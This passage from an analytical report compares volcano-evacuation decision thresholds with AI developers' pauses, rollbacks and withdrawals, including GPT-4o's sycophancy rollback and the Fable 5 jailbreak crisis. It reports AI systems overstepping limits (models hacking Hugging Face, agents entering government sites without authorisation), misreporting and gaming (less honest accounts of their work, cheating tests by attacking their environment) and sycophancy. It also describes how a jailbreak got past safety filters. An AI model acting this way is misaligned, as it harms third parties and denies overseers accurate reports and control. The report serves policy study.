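The developer in the example could also pause the model briefly and investigate. Suppose a two-day pause costs $2 million, prevents any harm while it lasts, and gives staff time for a test that always shows whether the model is dangerous. The developer would then pay for the $30 million restriction only if the model was dangerous. If the probability of danger is 0.5%, this plan costs $2.15 million on average, compared with $15 million for doing nothing and $30 million for restricting the model at once. If the probability is 4.3%, the plan costs $3.3 million on average, compared with $130 million for doing nothing and $30 million for restricting the model at once.

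The pause is now the better choice under all three pooling rules. It is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.07%, so even the two least worried experts should support it. When a pause would cause only a small loss, the developer may not need to resolve the experts' disagreement before acting.

Real tests are less reliable. If the test missed one dangerous model in five, a clean result would lower the mean only from 4.3% to about 0.9%, barely under the threshold. A pause also does little good unless someone uses it to learn something. During its two-week pause, OpenAI attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Afterwards it used smaller training runs to test how its models behaved.

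Officials near a volcano can rarely gain time so easily. People remain in danger while officials wait for more evidence, and evacuation is slow. An official told Longreads that evacuating Campi Flegrei would take at least 72 hours. Marzocchi and Woo give a rule for deciding whether to wait for the next scientific bulletin once the probability has passed the threshold. With a 10% threshold and a danger that is as likely to fall as to rise, officials should evacuate at once if waiting would leave more than another 10% of people unable to get out in time. Around Naples, where roads could become blocked, they would usually advise evacuating immediately. An AI developer that controls every copy of a model can often stop it within minutes and investigate afterwards.

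### Do false alarms destroy trust?

Even a well-chosen threshold produces mostly false alarms. If a developer acts whenever the probability of danger reaches 1%, and the experts judge it correctly, about 99 of every 100 alarms at that level will be false. Each one costs money, and 15 of the two-day pauses in the example would cost as much as the full restriction. If false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, later alarms will prevent less harm. Marzocchi and Woo count lost credibility as a harm from false alarms, though it is hard to measure.

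The best evidence on this comes from official tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a warning and asked what they had done. People's impressions of how often false alarms occurred did not match the real rate in their county, but the real rate helped predict whether they took protective action.

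*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found, in four surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern US, that neither the false-alarm rate for tornado warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. About 30% of the participants lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to act on a warning.

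Other results are just as mixed. Lim and colleagues cite Simmons and Sutter, who found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, even after allowing for the strength of the tornadoes and the length of the warning. They also cite Ripberger and others, who found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service. PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms made people less likely to follow weather warnings. By contrast, Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally don't reduce people's response if they understand the basis for the warning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends openness, but warns that a high rate of false alarms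 can weaken the response over time.

So false alarms probably weaken people's response somewhat in some places, but it is too strong to say that they destroy trust. A missed disaster can also damage trust, and an organisation that avoids acting only to protect its credibility may lose it anyway.

It is less clear how well this applies to AI. A family that shelters from a tornado usually loses less than an hour, while a pause can cost a developer millions, and the people who decide on the next pause will remember that expense. AI companies also face suspicion about their motives. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to tone down his warnings, while another investor found them credible. Explaining the reason for each alarm would probably help, as it seems to with weather warnings, but nobody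 has measured the effect of repeated false alarms about AI models.

### Acting unless someone shows the alarm is false

Staff who have half an hour to respond to an alert usually can't estimate C, L and P from scratch. One solution is to stop the model unless somebody can show that it's safe to continue. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts works this way. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" in time that the alert is false.

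OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas the cost-loss rule requires somebody to show that the danger is above the threshold before anyone acts. After 30 minutes people will often still be unsure, and under OpenAI's rule they would then pause. The lone alarmed expert doesn't have to persuade anybody, since her colleagues have to show that she is wrong.

The burden of proof works like a cost-loss rule with a low threshold. If "conclusively" means that staff must be 99% sure the alert is false, they will pause whenever the chance of a real violation is above 1%. That is the right threshold if the harm would be 100 times as bad as the pause. If it means 95% sure, the threshold is 5%, and the harm need only be 20 times as bad. OpenAI has never published the number, so two teams could read "conclusively" differently and make opposite decisions about the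 same alert.

A fixed default also applies the same standard to a small test and a large training run, although the training run costs much more to interrupt. Staff under pressure to keep a large run going may be tempted to call an alert false too soon. The alert may also take up to 30 minutes to reach them, so a model could continue for about an hour before anyone has to stop it.

A default like this makes sense for a short pause but would work badly for an evacuation, because nobody can prove that a restless volcano won't erupt. On Guadeloupe, the same standard could have kept people from their homes for years. A developer also needs to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to lift longer and more disruptive measures, such as OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as possibly Critical because it could not rule this out.

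### Who should set the threshold?

Volcanologists mostly think officials should set this threshold. Marti (2015), in *Scientific communication of uncertainty during volcanic emergencies*, writes that the decision to evacuate "belongs strictly to the decision maker". Marzocchi and Woo likewise leave C (the cost of acting) and L (the loss that acting would prevent) to officials, who may include political considerations. A volcanologist has no special knowledge of how much a society should pay to save a life.

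Scientists also have their own reasons to be cautious about raising an alarm. Marzocchi and Woo note that a 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow may seem too low for a volcanologist to recommend evacuation, but intolerably high to somebody who lives in its path. If scientists give only a recommendation, officials may not realise that it depends on the scientists' own view of how likely the danger must be before acting.

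It helps to agree on the threshold before a crisis. Marzocchi and Woo (2007), in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, tried their approach on an exercise about an eruption of Vesuvius. They argue that rules written in quiet times let others check the science beforehand and reduce the pressure on scientists during the emergency. But if everybody knows that the threshold is 10%, an expert who thinks the probability is 8% but wants an evacuation can say 12%. Keeping the threshold from the experts would make this harder, but would also make the rule less open to scrutiny.

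An AI developer is in a more awkward position than a civil official because it pays most of the cost of acting, while other people may bear much of the loss. Suppose the developer in the example would bear only $300 million of the $3 billion loss. If it considered only its own money, its threshold would be 10% instead of 1%, and it would leave the model alone under all three pooling rules. A developer can also change a threshold it sets for itself. Axios reports that Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but weakened that language in February 2026.

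These are good reasons for someone outside the company to set the threshold, or at least to estimate the loss. But governments can misjudge the threshold too. An official who expects blame for a disaster, but not for the cost of preventing one, tends to set it too low, as the French president's request for zero risk on Guadeloupe suggests. Officials also depend on the developer to tell them what a pause would cost, and the developer has an incentive to exaggerate.

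## What happened when deployed models were pulled back?

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Millions of people were already using the models. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts before the launch, but the company went ahead because other evidence looked good. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a finding was, and the government acted within about a day.

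### The testers' doubts about GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI updated the model every few months, combining many small changes that staff had tested separately. The April 2025 update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well, and people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this signal and the other changes together weakened its main training signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive agreement with users).

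Before launch, the update generally did well on the company's automated tests of personality and of skills such as maths and coding. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company called "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

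OpenAI then had to decide whether to trust good test results or a vague sense that something was wrong. It launched the update because users had reacted positively, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The trial was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges its trials partly by thumbs-up clicks, and it had just trained the model partly on such clicks. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well in the trial because it flattered them. The testers' doubts did not depend on those clicks, so they deserved more attention than they got. But OpenAI has not said how many testers had doubts, how strong the doubts were, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If they were uneasy about every update, the company could have learned very little from their unease about this one.

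### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. It expected most people to barely notice the change, so it didn't announce it. Users soon complained that the model praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reports that it even supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and the model provided them.

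Staff watched users' reactions for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night, about three days after the release began, and completed the rollback about five days after the release began.

OpenAI published a short explanation on April 29 and a much longer one on May 2. The software developer Simon Willison called the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a technical outage (Willison, 2025). The second explanation is frank about the company's mistakes, but OpenAI was reporting on itself and did not identify who overruled the testers or who ordered the rollback.

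OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to announce even subtle updates. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if trial results looked good and the only evidence was staff's judgment. That would give testers like those in April more influence. But OpenAI did not say how serious the testers' doubts would have to be, or who would make the decision if the testers disagreed.

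### Fable 5's three days in public

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to approved organisations, for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous requests. Before the release, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to get past these filters. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the US government of the release several times and the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

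Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and its main cloud provider, then found a bypass (a "jailbreak") that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

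The main events took little more than a day (times are Eastern):

| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass | Herrera and Nolan |
| Thursday evening to Friday morning | Amazon and at least five other companies call officials | Axios |
| Early Friday | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | An official, in Axios |
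| Friday, 1pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models offline | An Anthropic source, in Axios |
| Friday, 5:21pm | The export-control order arrives | Anthropic |
| Friday, about 10pm | Users lose access | Axios |

President Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. A US official later said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at Trump's direction. The official said that after the order arrived, Amodei realised he would have to take the models offline and called Lutnick back, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

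The government gave Anthropic little in writing. Reuters saw a copy of Lutnick's letter, in which he wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says he did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Anthropic said that evening that officials had described the bypass to it only verbally.

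It is unclear how much officials had checked before acting. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that the White House asked the National Security Agency to examine Amazon's findings, and that the agency confirmed that people could get past the safeguards. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export controls bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports Kessler as saying there was no review across government departments and that the law did not require one. None of these accounts includes the results of the government's tests.

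### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the bypass?

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly the administration's lead official on AI, gave the government's side the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said officials acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused their request to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the bypass or pausing access.

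A source close to Anthropic gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The source said the company had never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. A senior official said Anthropic had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. The source said there was no retreat and that executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

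Much of this dispute depends on what officials asked for at 1pm. If they offered a choice between a fix and a withdrawal, as Herrera and Nolan report, Anthropic did neither by the deadline. But it could hardly have built and tested a new filter in 90 minutes, so withdrawal would have been the only realistic option. If officials asked only for a withdrawal, Anthropic did not refuse a fix. A short written request stating the danger and what would satisfy the government would have prevented much of the argument.

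By either account, Anthropic kept the models online while it argued that the finding did not matter much. It could have taken Fable 5 down for a day while outsiders checked. That would have been far more disruptive than pausing an unreleased model, since Anthropic says it had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. But the company had warned that models this good at hacking were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, so officials had some reason to expect it to act quickly when someone got past those safeguards.

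### How serious was the bypass?

The administration and Anthropic could both have been right, because they were focused on different questions. The administration was mainly concerned that somebody had got past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos 5's hacking abilities, while Anthropic mainly wanted to know whether the bypass gave an attacker anything new.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code for the single flaw. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any ability specific to Mythos 5. These tests are strong evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous, but weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker might have achieved by developing the method further.

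That possibility is the best argument for the government's view. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. An attacker gains little by getting past a weak model's safeguards, but might gain much more with Fable 5. Officials told Fox Business that the bypass had given access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If their tests showed this, publishing even a summary would have greatly strengthened their case.

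The most useful outside opinion came from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws. Anthropic had shown her Amazon's report, and she writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it. The researchers had used code with known flaws and code with deliberately planted ones. The successful requests were ones that people defending computer systems make every day, and the researchers had to do several further steps by hand. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

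Moussouris was not fully independent, because Anthropic had chosen her. But she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), and she sits on an advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Techzine reports that more than 100 security experts asked the government in a letter to rescind the order. Moussouris says her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence of how much they value such models than of how serious the bypass was.

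The bypass also does not explain well why the order covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had a model with fewer safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, the news site Semafor reported that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved to use an earlier version of Mythos, and officials suspected one of the new ones of ties to China. If these concerns influenced the order, a better assessment of the bypass would have settled only part of the dispute.

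### Getting the models back

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, June 14. The next day they met researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced models, while Lutnick called in from a summit in France. By Tuesday the talks were at an impasse.

Sacks had said the government wanted to lift the restrictions once Anthropic fixed the bypass, but the two sides had no agreed test for the fix. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could get past. Many AI security experts think this is impossible, and Anthropic had said much the same when it released Fable 5. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate, and the company then made further changes. People familiar with the talks told Fortune (2026) that Amodei took a hands-off role, which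 reduced friction, while his co-founder Tom Brown met officials.

Access returned in two steps. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), on June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the restrictions and said the remaining ones would stay "until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On June 30 he withdrew the June 12 controls altogether, and Fable 5 came back the next day after more than 18 days offline.

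Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time and sent blocked requests to an older model. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was probably too pessimistic about blocking this one method, but right that doing so would have drawbacks. The filter stopped more harmless coding requests, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model now also refused basic biology questions.

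The company also promised the government that it would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary safety standard for the industry.

CAISI's opinion remains hard to interpret. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That does not strictly contradict the official's account, since strong safeguards may still not be strong enough, but it makes it less clear why Fable 5 was kept offline for so long.

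Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass is, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how much the bypass adds to what people can already do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
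- how easily someone can find or obtain it

If this scale had existed on June 12, the two sides might have noticed sooner that they were arguing about different things. The first criterion is close to Anthropic's question, and to apply the second, officials would have had to specify which of Mythos 5's abilities the bypass exposed. Anthropic has since published a version and asked for criticism. But the companies drafting the scale also sell AI models, so governments may not want to rely on it alone.

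### Different evidence, different time limits

OpenAI reacted to an incident in which people could see the model flattering users. The government reacted to the discovery of a capability, and Anthropic said nobody had shown it a bypass that had led to harm. Officials therefore needed a forecast much more than OpenAI did by that Sunday.

Nobody making the main judgments was independent in either case. OpenAI trained and tested the model, decided to launch it and later wrote the history of that decision. More organisations were involved with Fable 5, but most had their own interests. Anthropic was losing business every day the model stayed offline. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it is less likely to have raised the alarm simply to hurt the company. The administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since March over the military's use of its models. Sacks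 denied that this had influenced the order, and there is no direct evidence that it did, but the dispute made it harder for either side to trust the other's account.

The government had more time than its 90-minute deadline suggests. The order came nearly three hours after the deadline, and the models stayed online until about seven and a half hours after it. Officials could have fitted a 20-minute round of questions, like those on La Réunion, into Friday afternoon, but they would first have had to find experts with the right clearances and write the questions.

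Both withdrawals were reversible, but only OpenAI could reverse its decision on its own. Anthropic took its models down in less than five hours and could have restored them as quickly, but it needed the government's permission. Officials who order a withdrawal could reduce this problem by setting a date to review it and stating what evidence would justify ending it.

### What a panel of experts could have changed

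A simple expert elicitation might well have helped OpenAI before the launch. The company could have asked each tester privately how likely it was to have to withdraw the update within two weeks. If four testers had answered 5%, 10%, 10% and 30%, their average would have been about 14%. If a week's delay would have been enough to find the fault and done a twentieth as much harm as a public failure, the action threshold would have been 5%. The average would have been above that, so OpenAI should have delayed the launch, even though all four testers thought the update would probably be fine. These numbers are invented, but the testers' "slightly off" was easy to dismiss without any numbers attached.

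OpenAI could also have kept the testers' answers across updates to learn whose doubts deserved the most weight. With about five major updates a year, reaching the 15 seed questions recommended for scoring would have taken three years. Staff could have collected scores faster by also asking testers for forecasts about smaller changes.

A panel could also have helped with Fable 5. Specialists from Anthropic, Amazon, CAISI and the NSA, with a few outsiders such as Moussouris, could have estimated how likely the bypass was to help an attacker do something that other public models could not help with, and how likely a serious attack using it was within a week. Private answers would have shown whether the government's own specialists agreed with one another, and whether Amazon's researchers thought their finding justified a shutdown. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking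 abilities of all the leading models, which does not obviously support withdrawing only Anthropic's.

Some of the evidence was also easy to check. Anthropic said on the evening of the order that other public models could find the same flaws. A neutral team could probably have tested that claim within hours, whereas on Guadeloupe a second laboratory's correction took about five weeks to reach the prefect. However, officials may have had secret intelligence about Chinese access to Mythos that they could not share with most of a panel, in which case its members would have been judging only part of the danger.

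Other failures had little to do with expert judgment. Amazon's warning reached a cabinet member who does not directly oversee AI testing, and there was no settled procedure for what he should do next. Lawyers also disagree about whether the government had the power to act as it did, a question that a panel of security experts could not have answered. Lutnick used rules designed to control what US companies send abroad. The Harvard Law Review essay calls that legal basis "novel and uncertain", because someone who uses a model over the internet never receives the model itself. An article in Lawfare, written before the letter was public, found "at least a facially plausible legal framework".

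A panel also could not have made the two sides agree on how much risk to accept. Even if everyone had put the chance of a serious attack at 1%, Anthropic might have thought a worldwide shutdown unreasonable, while officials worried about foreign intelligence services might have thought it necessary. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules, and *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he presented the order as a step towards objective, government-wide standards. In August, senators still called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" (US Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

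## What happened when a developer found, or could not rule out, a dangerous capability?

GPT-4o and Fable 5 were already in public use when their problems were discovered. A developer that finds a danger before release has more time to decide what to do, but outsiders have less chance to check its reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI made several of these pre-release decisions in 2025 and 2026. They usually published their decisions and some of the evidence, but not how likely their experts thought the harm was. Outsiders could examine one set of findings, on cryptography, much more closely because Anthropic gave it to independent specialists two weeks before publishing it.

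### Precautions for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had put on any earlier model, although it had not established that the model needed them. These safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), are meant for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model reaches the capability threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make, obtain or use such a weapon. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 for any model that reached the threshold, and for any model that the company could not yet show was well below it.

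Anthropic wrote at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. It had ruled out only the need for the next level up. The company had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but it expected that a model in the near future might. Anthropic explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it therefore began preparing the safeguards early. Staff could then apply existing protections when the question was still open at the launch of Opus 4. Tadini and colleagues similarly advise volcano observatories to prepare early.

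Acting also had fairly small downsides. ASL-3 mainly added filters that block a narrow set of requests about these weapons, along with more than 100 measures to stop people from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic expected the filters to use a moderate amount of extra computing power and to block some harmless questions. It could remove them if later tests put Opus 4 below the threshold. The cost-loss rule gives a very low action threshold when the downsides of acting are small and the possible loss is enormous, so Anthropic could justify the decision without knowing much about how dangerous Opus 4 was.

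Anthropic did not publish a probability. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists Deloitte and SecureBio among the organisations the company consulted, and mentions an expert workshop organised by an industry body. But it argues that nobody can quantify the risk "in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". Such statistics don't exist, but the scientists on Montserrat also had none for a very large eruption of their volcano, and they still gave probabilities with wide ranges. Anthropic could have asked its experts to do the same, so that readers would know whether the experts thought the danger likely or barely possible. The public version also omits commercial secrets, preliminary analyses and details that might help an attacker.

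Anthropic had firmer evidence about the safeguards. In a public challenge, it had asked people to get past an earlier version of the filters and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who obtained an answer to the first question, only four obtained answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. The company warned that the filters on the released model were smaller and might be easier to defeat.

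*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay from the time of Opus 4's release, points out that policies like Anthropic's are voluntary because the United States has no binding rules for the most advanced models. The essay also cites a TIME article reporting that evaluators had found Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic acted cautiously on that finding, but only its own policy required it to, and it could change that policy.

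### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 began when its models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their abilities. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21 and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). For the test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products. It later repeated the conditions and concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the attack. The test therefore caused real harm partly because OpenAI had switched them off.

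Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but added that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). By July 24 AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI promised a technical report after it finished a review with outside advisers. By July 29 Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, to which OpenAI had contributed. OpenAI's own update had seven bullet points (Fortune, 2026). On August 18 OpenAI was still promising the report "in the coming weeks".

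During that period, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It also acknowledged a gap in its earlier monitoring, which had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

The company restarted its largest training run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It described the requirements in general terms. One was to keep risky work away from the internet. It did not say what test results would have kept the run on hold, so outsiders could not judge whether it restarted too soon.

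### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI announced its main decisions about Astra and the model that followed it quickly, but with only part of the evidence:

| Date (2026) | Decision | Evidence OpenAI cited | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Treat Astra as possibly Critical and pause work that falls short of new security rules | A few days of internal tests; "expert assessments" | Test scores; who the experts were and whether they agreed |
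| September 1 | Rate Astra as Critical and prepare a limited release | Scores on hacking tests; expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system | Who the experts were; how likely serious misuse was |
| September 28 | Do not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within a task | How likely the model was to cause harm |

OpenAI made its first decision very quickly. It concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, and told the public the next day. It also voluntarily told the White House, according to an official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. Earlier that week, though, an OpenAI engineer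 had told a security conference that the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

"Cannot rule out" is compatible with almost any probability. One expert might have thought there was a 2% chance that Astra was Critical and another a 70% chance, and both could have agreed to that wording. It was enough for OpenAI's purposes, because the company had decided to be careful with any model it could not clear. It was much less useful to a government or a rival developer deciding how worried to be. A range of probabilities from the experts would have been more informative, without revealing anything about how to hack a system.

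OpenAI gave better evidence on September 1. Astra scored 100% on a test of whether a model can write attacks that exploit known software flaws. The company suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the second test and discovered two unreported flaws while taking it. When experts directed Astra at a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

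This is strong evidence that Astra was dangerous in the wrong hands. But the definition of Critical that fits this evidence refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the published examples cover two. OpenAI's experts had to judge that Astra would do as well against others, which is plausible, but experts could reasonably give it different probabilities.

The September 1 rating confirmed the August 6 suspicion. One confirmed alarm is little evidence of how often such alarms are right. A developer would gradually learn how well calibrated its experts were if it recorded a probability each time it could not rule out a dangerous capability, and later recorded what it found.

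The decision to release the model depended on the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests from people trying to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 got past Astra's refusals, although OpenAI has other safeguards, including filters and monitoring. OpenAI also ran a test based on the Hugging Face incident, giving models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

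OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra and at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company acknowledged that this would also stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to find and fix their own weaknesses. Within about a month, OpenAI had moved from a partial pause to a restriction, and the burden had shifted from its own researchers to its customers.

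### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models. Beaumont's Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) explains that the company had disclosed cases in which its AI agents went beyond their instructions. Some agents had got into government websites without authorisation.

About a week later, on September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Zeff (2026), who first reported the decision in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, writes that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks alone, but it was less honest about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to continue without asking permission and to use outside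 tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Beaumont calls this a delay, while Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, follows the Journal in calling it a cancellation. Zeff adds that OpenAI would instead work on the safety of later, more capable models, so it had probably abandoned this version.

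OpenAI seems to have learned something from its trouble with GPT-4o 17 months earlier, since it kept its promise to block launches over problems such as deception. But this decision was easier than the one in 2025, because GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on formal tests as well as worrying the researchers. The decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do now if its researchers were worried but the test results were fine.

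### Did OpenAI slow down too late?

Independent experts mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra but thought the company should not have made it alone. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, called it "great news" that companies would stop a release when tests fell short, and asked for independent oversight. He also warned that training a model to do better on the failed tests might not fix the underlying fault. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

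Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was the most critical. He said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see" and that governments should set enforceable rules.

There is a good case that OpenAI's slowdown in July came too late. The company paused after its models had attacked another business, and then found gaps in its monitoring that it could have looked for earlier. It already had safeguards that, by its own account, would have stopped the attack. It also needed a second pause in September, after more agents had exceeded their instructions. The September pause is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI may have found some of those cases only by watching more closely, and some may date from before the new controls.

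OpenAI's timing was better with Astra, because it slowed the work before the model was released and before anyone had reported harm from it. The experience at Hugging Face probably helped, since OpenAI was already tightening its security when the worrying test results arrived. Volcanologists on Montserrat had likewise learned from Guadeloupe. But this kind of learning depends on someone suffering the first incident.

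### Two weeks of outside review

Anthropic handled a set of findings about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret, much more openly. Cryptography works because certain problems take too long to solve, so a model that can find a faster way to solve one of them has a dangerous capability. This capability is unusual because people can use the method without the model, so pausing the model doesn't remove the danger.

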